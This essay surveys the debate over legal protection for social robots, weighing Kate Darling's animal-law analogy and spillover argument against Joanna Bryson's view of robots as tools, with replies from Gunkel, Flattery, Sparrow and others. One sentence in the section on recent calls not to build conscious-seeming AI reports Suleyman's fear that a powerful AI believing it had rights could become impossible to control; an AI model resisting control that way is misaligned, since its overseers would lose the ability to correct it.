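# Should the law protect social robots from abuse? Kate Darling's case and Joanna Bryson's view of robots as tools

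## What did Kate Darling propose, and how does her argument run?

A social robot is a physical robot that acts with some autonomy and is designed to interact with people socially. Examples include robot pets, some electronic toys and the robotic seals in some nursing homes. In April 2012 Kate Darling, then at the MIT Media Lab, presented a paper at the We Robot conference in Miami that asked whether the law should protect such robots from abuse, roughly as it protects animals. Her reasons concern the people who own the robots, watch them and grow fond of them. She did not think that robots feel anything. She predicts what people will come to want from the law, and she also argues for giving it to them.

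Pleo, a toy dinosaur that went on sale in 2007, has green rubbery skin, big eyes and a sensor that registers its position in space. Darling (2021) recounts in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* that when someone lifts Pleo by the tail, it squirms and shakes its head, then whimpers more loudly the longer it hangs there. Soon after the launch, videos of Pleo "torture" appeared online. Some viewers found them funny. Darling (2012) reports in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, the version of her paper for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, that others accused the people behind the videos of horrible cruelty.

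If the dinosaur in such a video belongs to a neighbour, whoever breaks it has damaged the neighbour's property and can expect to pay for it. If it belongs to the person who breaks it, property law generally doesn't forbid the act. The protection belongs to the owner, who can waive it. Some people think this is enough. "Robots already have protection. It's called 'property law'," remarked one participant in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of how people react to robot abuse. Animal abuse law binds owners too, so a farmer may not mistreat his own chickens, nor a pet owner her own dog. Darling asks whether a rule that binds owners should also cover Pleo.

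### Protection, rights and indirect duties

A rule of that sort is a legal protection, which forbids certain treatment of a thing whether or not the thing holds a right. Legal personhood goes much further. It is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name, as people and companies do. A law can stop the owner of a historic building from demolishing it without giving the building rights or making it a person. Darling proposes similarly limited protection for robots, although she at first used the word "rights" for it.

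Darling does not claim that present robots have moral standing, which would mean that people can wrong them and owe them something for their own sake. She relies instead on indirect duties, which are duties concerning a thing that people owe to other people. The best-known version comes from Immanuel Kant, who taught that people have no direct duties to animals, because animals are not rational agents, but must still not be cruel to them. "He who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men," he told his students, in the wording that Regev (2026) quotes in *Does Claude Feel The Whip?*, an essay that applies the same thought to chatbots. On this account, a man who beats his dog fails in a duty to humanity, not to the dog. The account is useful to Darling because it seems to allow for duties concerning things to which nobody owes anything directly.

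### The forecast

Darling starts from anthropomorphism, the tendency to ascribe human or animal feelings and intentions to things that may lack them. People have named their cars for decades, but Darling claims that they respond to robots as if the machines were alive, even when they know in detail how the machines work, and that with social robots this response is partly involuntary.

One of Darling's best examples is a robot that nobody had designed to be likeable. The US military tested a robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them. It had six legs, like a stick insect, and each time it lost one in an explosion it continued on the rest. The colonel in command called off the test as "inhumane" because he could not stand to watch the robot drag itself forward on its last leg. Soldiers have given other robots names, battlefield promotions and "purple hearts", and have become very upset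 when the machines "died".

Robots designed to provoke such reactions get more of them. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, knew it was a robot, yet some reported taking it out of the room before changing their clothes, or feeling guilty when they put it back in its box. Nursing homes use Paro, a robotic baby seal that reacts to touch and learns individual voices, in therapy, and most of the patients who work with it treat it as if it were alive. Students at MIT often put up a curtain between themselves and Kismet, a robot that simulates emotion with its face, because its expressions distracted them.

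Darling draws on the psychologist Sherry Turkle to explain why this goes beyond what children do with dolls. A child who comforts a doll is pretending and can stop at will, but a robot that demands attention triggers responses that people do not fully control. In a 2013 talk at the Berkman Center, which Zuckerman (2013) wrote up in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, Darling gave three causes of the effect: the robot has a body, seems to move of its own accord, and mimics expressions that people associate with states of mind.

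Darling uses animal protection to show how feelings about robots could lead to law. Philosophers who defend animal rights usually appeal to sentience or pain, but Darling argues that legislators have more often followed popular affection. Bans on horse slaughter in the United States reflect many Americans' strong opposition to killing horses for meat, while many Europeans eat horse without misgivings. No biological difference between horses and cows justifies treating them so differently. Early campaigns to save the whales interested very few people, and support rose dramatically only after recordings of whale song reached the public. Darling suggests that even people's horror at seeing a kitten held by the tail may owe more to the kitten's visible reaction than to the details of its pain. If attachment decides which animals get protection, and people are growing attached to robots, then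 society may someday want to protect robots too, regardless of their capacities.

This seems plausible, but the animal examples support it less firmly than they appear to. Horses, cows, whales and kittens can all suffer, so even if attachment explains why lawmakers favour some of them over others, lawmakers may still be choosing only among creatures they believe can feel. Darling concedes that many people will want to draw the line at something that does not suffer, and that public arguments for protecting animals rarely treat anthropomorphism as a justification. Sympathy also does not reliably lead people to demand legislation. Darling reports that at a workshop she ran at the Lift conference in Geneva, most of the people who had just balked at hitting robot dinosaurs called legal protection for them ridiculous.

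### The case for protection

Even if people will want a law, that is not obviously a reason to pass it. Darling called her conference paper descriptive and offered it as a basis for normative discussion, but she also took up some of that discussion herself. *Silicon Rights* (2012), a blog post that reproduces long passages of the paper, shows how she did so.

Darling wrote that whether the law should protect robots depends largely on what law is for. If law is a social contract, a set of rules that most people agree on and then apply to everyone, a widespread wish to protect robots is itself a reason to protect them. If lawmakers should instead use law to shape people's preferences for the greater good, that wish settles little, and they have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of protection. Darling does not choose between these views, but she adds a practical consideration that she thinks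 carries some weight under either. When legislators ignore an issue that people feel strongly about, some of those people become discontented, stop complying or take "justice" into their own hands, so if the law is easy to adjust, it may be worth adjusting. She says that refusing to protect robots would not lead to anarchy.

Her remaining reasons do not depend on popular demand. Parents whose toddler kicks a robotic pet usually step in, partly because the toy was expensive and partly because the child might go on to kick a cat or another child. Small children have trouble telling lifelike machines from live animals, and Darling thinks it may be sensible to teach them to be considerate towards both. Parents can do this at home without the law, but a general rule could also discourage the behaviour elsewhere and spare a child the sight of older children on the playground "torturing" the same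 kind of robot that she loves at home.

For adults, Darling turns to Kant. If people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves, she reasons, the same is true of people who treat robotic companions that way, because even well-informed adults subconsciously blur the line between alive and lifelike. The argument relies on spillover, meaning that how someone treats robots affects how they later treat people or animals. It is the paper's most ambitious argument, and philosophers have since raised several objections to it.

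According to Zuckerman, Darling had two further considerations by the time of the Berkman talk. Someone who abuses a robot may hurt a person who has bonded with it, and the harm could be serious if that person is a child or an elderly patient who cannot tell the robot from a living creature. Robot abuse might also be a warning sign. Some US states investigate possible child abuse after a report of animal abuse in a household, because they worry that the two go together, and Darling asked whether cruelty to robots could be evidence of similar trouble. This second claim is weaker than Kant's, because cruelty to robots could be a sign of trouble without causing it, and a law that prevented the cruelty would not necessarily fix the underlying trouble.

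Tim Davies of the Berkman Center, who was in the audience, objected that Darling was doing virtue ethics, which is about people's character, whereas law generally deals with the consequences of what they do. He also noted that some legal systems already treat simulated images of child abuse as a problem, a precedent that might help her case. Jessa Lingel of Microsoft Research asked whether the argument that people should treat robots well so that they treat other people well would also support labour protections for robots, for the sake of human workers. Darling answered that rights should follow needs and that there is no evidence that robots mind working long hours. This answer fits poorly with her case for protecting robots from abuse, because there is also no evidence that robots mind being kicked.

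### The difficulties she raises herself

In her 2012 paper, Darling called the question of whether the law should protect social robots "by no means simple". She set out much of the case against protection and did not end by recommending a statute.

A statute would need to define "social robot". Darling's trial definition in the Spectrum article requires that the robot have a body, behave with some autonomy, and be designed specifically for social interaction with humans. She points out that this excludes the military robots, including the minesweeper that so upset the colonel, because people bonded with those by accident. A looser definition might cover far too much. The law would also have to say what counts as mistreatment and, in the words of the conference paper, what constitutes "death". Darling expects that courts and legislators could settle many of these points by analogy with animal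 abuse law, though some hard cases would remain. One might be a factory reset, which has no equivalent in animals.

Legal protection would also have drawbacks. The state would have to pay to set up and enforce the rules. Owners would lose some freedom over things they have bought, which could distort prices and discourage both the production of social robots and useful research and development. In the passages that *Silicon Rights* reproduces, Darling allows that protection could instead raise the market value of social robots and speed their spread. That would worry critics who fear a society that no longer distinguishes the real from the fake. It would also give companies more opportunity to exploit people's emotional bonds with their products, although she notes that lawmakers will have to deal with exploitation whether or not they protect robots.

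### From "rights" to "protection"

Darling took *Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots* (2012) to Miami. She wrote of "limited legal rights" for robotic companions in the abstract and of "second-order rights" in the text. The Spectrum article, published that September, already had "protection" in its title. When the paper appeared as a chapter in the collection *Robot Law* in 2016, its title was *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, with a subtitle about anthropomorphism, empathy and violent behaviour. It had grown from 18 pages to 25, and the phrase in the abstract was now "limited legal protections".

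The new wording fits the argument better, because speaking of a right raises the question of whether a robot deserves one, and Darling's reasoning doesn't depend on the answer. In a review of *Robot Law*, Sousa e Silva (2016) finds three grounds in the chapter for preventing or punishing robot abuse: doing so protects social values by discouraging violence of any kind, it spares other people, mainly children, and the abuse may indicate a deeper dysfunction such as a violent personality. Darling had raised the third at the Berkman Center, but it does not appear in the Spectrum article. The chapter also discusses manipulation through social robots and the fear that they will replace human contact in the care of children and the elderly. Sousa e Silva found it hard to say whether either the reasons or the public sentiment would be strong enough to produce robot-protection laws.

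He also noticed a tension within the book. Its opening chapter warns lawmakers against the "android fallacy", the mistake of regulating a robot by its form instead of its function. A driverless car, for example, should be subject to the same liability rules whether its software is in the dashboard or in a humanoid robot at the wheel. But form matters a great deal in Darling's proposal, since a vacuum cleaner with a face might qualify for protection that a plain one would not. She could reply that her rules are meant to address robots' effects on people, which do depend on form, but this reply works only to the extent that those effects are real.

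### Animals as the main comparison

In 2012 Darling used animal law as a precedent. In *The New Breed*, a book first published in 2021, she compares robots with animals on nearly everything. She thinks comparing robots with humans has misled people by feeding an exaggerated fear of losing jobs, raising strange questions about who is responsible when a robot does harm, and causing moral panic over emotional attachment. People have long used animals for work, as weapons and as companions, and animals supplemented human abilities without replacing them. She says plainly that the comparison has limits, since animals are alive and can feel, while robots suffer "no differently than a kitchen blender".

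She had become more cautious in her claims about abuse. In Selinger's interview with her, *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots* (2021), she agreed that the link between robot abuse and cruelty to people is an empirical question that has not yet been answered. She also gave an unflattering history of the Kantian argument. Animal activists in the 1800s could not persuade society to protect animals by law for the animals' own sake, so they began to claim that people who are cruel to animals will be cruel to people. She said that they had no evidence for this, and that the claim caught on because it suited prejudices about the lower classes. She still expected some places to pass laws against violence towards certain lifelike robots, on grounds as arbitrary as those for protecting whales, though she did not claim that this was the best path.

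Darling's forecast held up better over the decade than her justification did. In her 2021 account of the Pleo affair, she writes that she is not satisfied with intuition and wants the rules to be guided by evidence of whether and how robots change behaviour. If researchers showed that abusing lifelike robots harms the people who do it, regulation similar to animal abuse law might follow. She suspects that researchers may never fully resolve the matter, and that legislators may follow their emotions whatever the research finds.

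Darling still values the feelings people have for robots. In *Do we love robots more than animals?*, an essay for the RSPCA, the British animal welfare charity, she rejects some people's advice to stop anthropomorphising robots and treat them as tools. When a soldier risks his life for a machine, or a child hugs one, she sees someone whose first instinct is to be kind. Her practical conclusion is that if people can care this much for a device that feels nothing, they should notice how selectively they care for animals, which do feel, and treat them much better. She does not think that robots and animals should receive the same treatment.

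She repeated the forecast in February 2025 on the Information Security Forum's podcast *Robot Ethics and the Future of Human-Robot Interaction*. People have used most animals as tools and products and made companions of some, and she predicts "the exact same with robots and AI". However, the regulation she calls for most firmly would bind manufacturers. According to the Sanford School of Public Policy's write-up of her lecture at Duke University, Darling described companion apps that use emotional cues to sell paid upgrades, and users who suffered real distress when features disappeared. She said that only regulation can address this, because no one else has an incentive to act. In 2012 she had listed the exploitation of emotional bonds as a possible downside of protecting robots, and by the time of the interview with Selinger she was calling the problem urgent and a matter for consumer protection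 law.

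## Why does Joanna Bryson say that robots should be treated as tools?

Joanna Bryson holds the tool view, which is that robots are artefacts people own and that nobody owes them moral obligations. Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, wrote *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), a chapter in a book on artificial companions. In it, she gives the Tamagotchi, an electronic "pet" that needs regular attention, as an example of a product that exploits human empathy. She wants people to stop mistaking such products for companions. She complained about the commercial exploitation of people's feelings for machines before Darling came to see it as urgent.

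Bryson became interested in the subject in the mid-1990s, when she worked at MIT on a humanoid robot that did not function. She told Eric Molinsky for his podcast *Imaginary Worlds* that it was a torso with a head, cameras for eyes and no arms. People who came by told her it would be unethical to unplug it. When she said it wasn't plugged in, they answered that if she plugged it in, it would be unethical to unplug it.

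Bryson makes four claims in the chapter. Servants are useful, and having them is fine as long as nobody is dehumanised. A robot can do a servant's work without being a person. People may rightly own robots. Nobody should let owners believe that their robots are persons. Bryson explains that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own. She also defines robots more broadly than Darling does, including any digital assistant that listens and talks.

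### What misplaced sympathy costs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is safer to be generous in treating things as agents, because failing to recognise a sentient being would be such a grave mistake. Bryson replies that this generosity also has drawbacks.

Bryson thinks that individuals lose out when they give a machine time, money and attention that they would otherwise give to people. She thinks that humans can keep up only so many relationships, and that robots are tempting because they are less risky. An owner can delete a robot's memory of something stupid she did, or switch it off when she wants an early night. Bryson suspects that radio, television and computer games have already absorbed much of people's drive to socialise, and that this explains the decline of community life in the twentieth century. She offers this as the simpler explanation but does not test it. She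 also concedes that isolated elderly people are healthier with dogs, so attachment to a robot might sometimes do good. Whether it does presumably depends on whether the robot replaces human company or provides company that the owner would otherwise lack.

In institutions, treating robots as more than tools lets people escape blame. When a tool causes damage, the fault usually lies with its operator, or with the manufacturer if the tool was badly made. Bryson objected to military research on robots that would make moral decisions, because a commander could then blame the robot. She compares this to blaming privates as "bad apples", and ignoring the chain of command, after American soldiers abused detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Her civilian example is a train that fails to make its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station early on a Sunday, when no one is there to apologise or to find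 a taxi to the airport. The railway has reduced its responsibility from what a person could do to what a machine can do, and it also decides how much to spend on the machine.

This second argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on guesses about how people would otherwise spend their time. But it is an argument against holding robots responsible, which Darling never proposed. A rule against torturing Pleo would not change who is liable for what robots do.

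### The duty on builders

Bryson argues that a robot is frustrated only if someone gives it goals it cannot meet, and minds this only if someone programs it to find frustration distressing. A robot might sensibly detect ill treatment, report it and avoid the abuser until its owner hears of it, but it need not suffer to do so. She concludes that owners owe their robots only the common decency that applies to any artefact. She remarks that people disapprove of taking a sledgehammer to a rare car, but no law forbids it.

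Bryson holds builders responsible for making robots that people can treat as tools. They should back up each robot's memory continuously to a remote store, mass-produce interchangeable bodies, make robots that cannot suffer, and avoid the human form where they can. Owners should have access to the robot's program as well as its social interface. In a fire, nobody should have to hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot, because the robot can resume its work in a new body.

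Darling had wondered how a statute would define a robot's "death", and Bryson's design would largely remove that question. But whoever runs the remote store can alter or withdraw the robot's memory, a drawback Bryson does not discuss. Darling later described users' distress when companion apps lost features.

In a 2016 addition to an older blog post, Bryson put the reasoning behind the duty more simply. People will own whatever they manufacture, and it would be wrong to own something with moral standing, so people should not manufacture anything with moral standing.

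### Moral standing as a choice

That duty would be precarious if scientists might one day discover moral standing in a machine, whatever its makers had intended. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) denies that moral standing (“patiency” in philosophy) is something to be discovered. Human cultures have already conferred it on certain books and flags, so they could confer it on robots. She asks whether they should. Because robots are artefacts, people decide both what status to give them and what sort to build.

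Bryson requires that any answer to whether humans should have obligations to robots be coherent and disturb existing norms as little as possible. She then asks who would gain from such obligations. The main benefit she finds for humans is that creating something to which they owe obligations flatters them. She allows that, in the long run, it might also be a simpler way to control very complex intelligence. But sellers and operators would find it easier to shed responsibility, and customers might spend on a robot what their children or parents need. The machines would lose nothing if builders left out rivalry, longing for status and fear of injury, unless unbuilt machines have rights. She concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

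This argument has a gap. Bryson says that people can stay agnostic about whether AI has experiences because they can avoid building systems that suffer, and that they know they can do this because no existing system suffers. But someone who is agnostic about machine experience does not know that no existing system suffers. If builders could create suffering by accident, they would not fully control whether their machines suffer. Bryson partly answers this by saying that even if useful intelligence turned out to require pain and social striving, society would not have to grant such machines standing and could stop, deliberate and legislate.

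The best argument Bryson knows against her view is the spillover argument, which Darling also uses. Bryson answers it with the Principles of Robotics, which she helped write. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, issued them in 2011. They describe robots as tools and products for which humans are responsible. Under the fourth principle, designers should not deceive vulnerable users and should make it clear that a robot is a machine.

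The group found this principle the hardest to word because many toys and therapy robots work by seeming alive. They settled for letting the buyer find out how the robot's "mind" works, even if only through online documentation. Bryson thinks people can then feel for a robot as they feel for a character in a novel, while knowing they owe it nothing.

In 2017 Bryson and two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, wrote about legal personhood in *Of, for, and by the People*. The European Parliament had raised the possibility of an "electronic personality" for robots as a way to assign liability. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that hundreds of AI and robotics experts condemned the proposal in an open letter. Bryson and her co-authors pointed out that personhood works for companies because the law can hold the humans behind them to account. A purely synthetic person might have nobody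 behind it, and would work very well as a shell company.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* describes laws in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) that deny personhood to AI, apparently because their supporters thought that extending personhood beyond humans would dilute human rights. These laws do not prevent Darling's proposal. Idaho's statute also denies personhood to animals, but the state still punishes cruelty to them.

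### The quarrel over "slave"

Bryson chose the title of her 2010 chapter to attract attention. She told Molinsky that her first paper on the subject, "Just an Artifact", had made little impression and that a second attempt under another title had done no better. When she got another chance, she hoped to be "third time lucky". Readers took her to mean that robots could be human and that people should treat them badly anyway.

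In her 2015 blog post, Bryson wrote that she had assumed everyone agrees humans cannot be slaves, so calling robots slaves would clearly mean that they are not human. She now realised that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she had stopped using the line in talks. In 2021 she added that the metaphor might by then seem "insane", though electrical engineers had long called components "master" and "slave". Although she withdrew the word, she still held that robots should be treated as tools. Others still make the comparison. In The Irish Times' *‘I apologised to Claude’* (2026), a columnist wonders whether conscious AI would make the company that owns it a benevolent slave owner.

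Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, told Molinsky that defenders of American slavery had also said that slaves were not human or intelligent. Molinsky answered that robots really are not human. This seems a fair reply, since the slaveholders' premise was false. Hampton then argued that even if robots never become conscious, people who treat a thing like a slave will show some of the effects that slavery had on owners. This is another version of the spillover claim, and Bryson's chapter is somewhat vulnerable to it because she compares robots with the live-in servants of Virginia Woolf's day. She also offered another metaphor, in which a robot that takes all its goals from its owner is an extension of the owner's mind, so there is no one else for the owner to be master of.

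### A whimpering robot and an audience of children

Suppose a man takes a hammer to his own robot dinosaur in a park, and it whimpers while several small children watch. Darling has reason to want a rule against this, for the children's sake. Bryson would treat the act like smashing a rare car, and she would also ask why the manufacturer made the toy whimper when it didn't need to.

Darling and Bryson agree that the man does not wrong the dinosaur. Bryson writes that people have obligations regarding robots but not to them, and an indirect duty works the same way. Her view of robots as tools therefore rules out a law for the dinosaur's sake but allows one that protects the children. Bryson has reason to be wary even of that law, because it might confirm the children's belief that someone can hurt the toy. Darling expects small children to have trouble with the distinction anyway.

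Bryson's milder remedy fails in this case. She hopes the information that the Principles give buyers will let "most healthy adult citizens" make sensible decisions, but a four-year-old in the park won't have read it. Her stronger remedy, a dinosaur that does not whimper, would spare the children but also remove much of what makes Pleo worth buying.

### Gunkel's objections to both

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, asks in *The Other Question* (2018) whether robots can have rights and whether they should. Bryson holds that they can but should not, and Darling that they cannot but should. Gunkel's questions fit Darling's early talk of "second-order rights" better than her later talk of protection. Other writers think that robots could have rights, and should have them if they had the relevant capacities. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane,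 van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) reject the question of robot rights, arguing that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights.

Gunkel objects that Bryson demands a kind of asceticism, since people must refrain from building certain machines and also resist the social responses they already have to existing ones. He adds that keeping robot slaves might corrupt the masters. Bryson is more permissive than his first objection suggests. She does not mind people naming or petting their robots, as long as most of the population understands what robots are and spends time and money on them accordingly. She has also complained that Gunkel overlooked her concern for the machines themselves, since she argues against building anything that could fear injury or humiliation.

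Gunkel objects to Darling's case that sentiment is an unreliable basis for protection, because it varies from person to person, and that her approach values robots only for what they do for humans. The first objection is serious for anyone drafting the statute, though Darling would answer that animal law is no less arbitrary. The second has less force while robots have no interests of their own to neglect, but it would matter a great deal if they acquired some.

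### Can design remove attachment?

If Darling is right that even well-informed users respond to robots as if they were alive, documentation will not stop them. Plain design will not always stop them either, judging by the minesweeper, which upset its colonel even though it had no face or voice. Bryson is not immune either. She admired the engineering in a video from the robotics company Boston Dynamics, in which an engineer poked a humanoid robot with a stick as it tried to lift boxes, but she told Molinsky that her gut response was presumably the same as his.

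Bryson can accept all this. She wants people's decisions about money, time and blame to reflect what they know, and a person who winces at the video can still decide sensibly. But her comparison with novels is less reassuring than she makes it sound, because a robot, unlike a character in a novel, can be programmed to respond to a person's moods and plead with them to buy an upgrade.

The bigger difficulty is commercial, because a company that followed Bryson's specification would give up the features that make people want a companion, while its competitors kept them. The Principles are only guidance, so no company has to follow them. Bryson expects people with something to sell, whether "weapons, robots, or even books", to exploit such intuitions. The duty she places on builders therefore seems to need the kind of consumer regulation that Darling now asks for, and on this point the two are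 closer than their titles suggest.

By 2025, Bryson was hearing almost every week from people who believed their chatbot was sentient. She published her reply in *Sense of sentience* (Bryson, 2025). She tells them that companies pay people to help create a "facade of human-likeness", and that what feels like a personal companion is a small interface to a model that millions of others share. She compares it to a magic mirror that mixes the user's reflection with the average of a culture. She stresses that these correspondents are a tiny fraction of users. Still, they came to believe their chatbot was sentient despite having access to plenty of information about how chatbots work.

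### Recent calls not to build conscious-seeming AI

Others have since argued that builders have this duty, mostly when writing about chatbots and AI agents. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, argues that AI is not conscious and that developers must not train it to act as though it were. Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, directs much of his criticism at Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic trains Claude on a document in which the company says it is unsure whether Claude has moral standing and considers the question live enough to warrant caution. Suleyman replies that Claude's expressions of the same uncertainty are not evidence of anything, because the company trained it to make them. That is a good reason to distrust what Claude says about itself, but it does not show that Claude lacks experiences. Suleyman bases that claim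 on the view that consciousness is probably biological, while granting that the science is unsettled.

His main fear is that a powerful system that believed it had rights might be impossible to control, whereas Bryson worries about people who use machines to escape blame. The neuroscientist Anil Seth shares the broader conclusion. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which he co-wrote, he considers even AI that only seems conscious highly undesirable.

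Naaman and Pasquale (2026) report in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that Anthropic has banned abusive behaviour towards its models. The ban resembles the law Darling asked legislators for, but a company's terms of use bind only its users, and these models have no bodies. Naaman and Pasquale argue that tests alone can never establish that an AI is conscious, because someone must always interpret the results. Bryson had earlier made the stronger claim that there is no fact about moral standing to discover.

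Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose personhood for AI partly on the same grounds as the 2017 paper. They want humans to remain in control of AI systems, and they want a register of those systems so that nobody can use one as a shield against liability. They also recommend building AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, describes how engineers might do this. One method is to make a network more like a lookup table, which only matches each input to a stored output and so has almost none of the features on which theories of consciousness rely.

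This is the closest thing yet to an engineering programme for Bryson's duty, and it might close the gap in her argument by making accidental suffering less likely. It would do little to stop people getting attached to robots, because a robot that runs on a lookup table can whimper as convincingly as any other. Pleo presumably has almost no capacity for consciousness, and the people at Darling's workshop still balked at hitting it.

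## Does the argument against cruelty to animals carry over to machines that cannot suffer?

In the 2016 version of her paper, Darling wrote that Kant's argument against cruelty to animals "logically extends" to robotic companions. Whether it does depends on what the argument assumes about animals. In 2023 the philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, set it out step by step and defended it against most of its critics. With one of his assumptions written out separately, it runs as follows:

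1. Some robots look and behave like creatures that can feel.
2. People who regularly mistreat things that look and behave like this become more likely to mistreat other people.
3. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to mistreat other people.
4. Therefore, people ought to avoid mistreating such robots.

This is a conclusion about how people should behave. To reach a law, Darling needs a further premise:

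5. If people ought to avoid some conduct for this reason, the law should forbid it, unless a ban would cost too much or something else would work better.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual, and premise 3 is moral. Premise 5 is mainly a moral claim about what law is for, but judging whether a ban would be too burdensome requires facts. To "mistreat" a robot here means to treat it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral standing. The word "regularly" matters because a man who smashes one robot dinosaur and never does it again is not forming a habit. Flattery uses "rights" for any protection that a society gives, even by custom, so his "robot rights" include the legal protection that Darling proposes.

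Flattery assumes the moral premise, and few people would dispute it if it is treated as a rule that other considerations can outweigh. Most objections are to the claim about spillover or to the step from morality to law.

### Animals suffer and robots do not

In a 2018 paper, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison with animals. They grant that people get attached to both robots and animals and use both as helpers. But they think that the capacity to suffer "drives a wedge between animals and robots", and that talk of future robots suffering can only be metaphorical. The legal philosopher John Danaher, who quotes their paper at length in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), thinks they reject the comparison too quickly. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so he thinks people have to judge by behaviour, and that a robot that behaved just like a sentient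 animal would deserve moral consideration.

Danaher's reply would give some robots standing in their own right, which Darling doesn't need. Flattery's reply suits Darling better. It holds that Kant accepted that animals feel but did not base his case against cruelty on it, so a robot's lack of feeling does not weaken that case. This seems right, but most people who support animal cruelty laws today presumably do so because animals suffer. Since robots don't suffer, a law protecting them would have to be justified by the effect of abuse on people alone.

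Paula Sweeney, whom Flattery quotes, bases the objection on what people believe about robots rather than on what robots feel. People believe that a dog yelps because it is in pain, but they don't believe this of a robot. Someone who smashes robots is therefore getting used to smashing things he believes feel nothing, which may not affect how he treats things he believes can feel. Flattery replies that people's moral reactions depend more on what they see than on what they believe. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, Spot, and many viewers felt uncomfortable or angry although they knew Spot was a machine. Flattery worries that someone who keeps suppressing this reaction will gradually lose it, and people need the same reaction to stop them hurting each other.

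But the video shows only that people can wince at a machine, not that someone who stops wincing at robots will stop wincing at people. Johnson and Verdicchio point to farmers and abattoir workers, who are violent to real animals as part of their jobs without becoming violent to humans. Flattery himself knows of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat other people.

### Changing the robot instead

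Johnson and Verdicchio also raise a stronger objection to Darling's case. Even if cruelty to humanoid robots did make people crueller to each other, lawmakers could restrict how companies design robots instead of what people do to them, for example by forbidding robots that look too human or show signs of suffering. Lawmakers don't have that option with animals, because nobody can redesign a dog so that it doesn't yelp.

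Flattery reaches a similar principle, which he calls "Minimize Sentient Appearance": other things being equal, designers should make robots seem as little able to feel as possible. He argues that anyone who accepts the Kantian argument should prefer this to a law against abuse, because it avoids the risk to people instead of managing it, and because robot rights would be a contentious change. His principle is also stricter than the transparency rule in the Principles of Robotics that Bryson helped write. A company could satisfy that rule with a see-through panel that exposes the robot's circuits, even if the robot still whimpered.

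So Darling's own argument leads to something close to Bryson's advice to builders. Darling does have an answer, which is that redesign can deprive people of benefits that a ban on abuse would leave in place. A rule against lifelike robots, for example, would take Paro, the robotic seal, away from nursing-home patients who enjoy it. Flattery allows for exceptions where lifelike features do some good, as they might in health care. Darling's law makes most sense for robots of that kind. It makes less sense for Pleo, since the manufacturer could leave out the whimper and the buyer would lose only some entertainment.

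### Cruelty as a vice in itself

In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow (2020) wants an argument that does not depend on spillover. Researchers have argued for decades about whether violent games and pornography change behaviour, and he thinks spillover arguments convince only people who already believe them. He turns to virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they show. In one of his examples, a man is polite to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people will find this racist and wrong, although neither robot feels anything. Similarly, he argues, only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so the enjoyment is a vice whatever it leads to.

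Judging an act by the vice it shows, rather than by its effect on later behavior, changes which acts are wrong. An engineer who kicks the robot Spot to demonstrate its balance, and takes no pleasure in it, may show no vice. Someone worried about spillover would still want to know whether years of kicking had made him callous toward people or animals.

Sparrow did not feel a matching inclination to praise kindness to robots, such as that of a man who pats his robot dog every day, takes it for walks and gives it treats. He offers two explanations for why cruelty to the dog could be a vice when kindness to it doesn't seem to be a virtue. The first is that people condemn failed attempts at harm more readily than they praise failed attempts at help. A bungled murder attempt is nearly as bad as murder, but hopelessly incompetent help makes people doubt the helper's motives. The second is Aristotle's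 view that virtue requires practical wisdom, including some understanding of how the world works. A wise person would know that a robot cannot benefit from kindness, but cruelty can be a vice without any such wisdom.

When a child hugs a robot, Darling sees someone whose first instinct is to be kind. Sparrow could partly agree, since he allows that a person who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be reacting out of concern for dogs, which would be evidence of a kind disposition. But he denies that habitually patting the robot is a virtue.

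Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that deliberate cruelty takes knowledge too, because people have to know what would count as harm before they can set out to do it. He also considers whether someone could practise kindness on robots to be kind to people later, but he doubts that anyone can separate practice from real kindness so neatly. His best point is that Sparrow is inconsistent in discounting kindness to robots because nobody benefits from it while condemning cruelty to them even though nobody suffers. Sparrow can answer only by insisting that vice needs no practical wisdom, which Coeckelbergh disputes.

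Sparrow regretted that he had not tested how many people share his intuition. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They asked 146 adults in the United States to read short descriptions of people treating robots well or badly, then rate the person's virtue and how permissible the act was. The researchers concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty, but the result is shaky. Answers to the three questions about permissibility agreed poorly, with a reliability score of 0.29 where researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. The researchers also inferred symmetry because a cubic curve fitted the ratings best. Every cubic curve is symmetrical about some point, but that point need not be where praise turns into blame. A survey also cannot refute Sparrow's main claim, which is about how people should judge.

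### Standing that depends on other people

Coeckelbergh has also worked out the fullest alternative to Darling's argument. He starts from Kant's argument about dogs, which he calls "the Kantian dog", and asks how people's relations with a robot could give it the same kind of indirect moral standing. He thinks any one of four conditions is enough: other people would think badly of whoever mistreated the robot, someone has become attached to it, people are playing or working with it and it is desirable that they continue, or its users are seriously unsure whether it has moral standing of its own.

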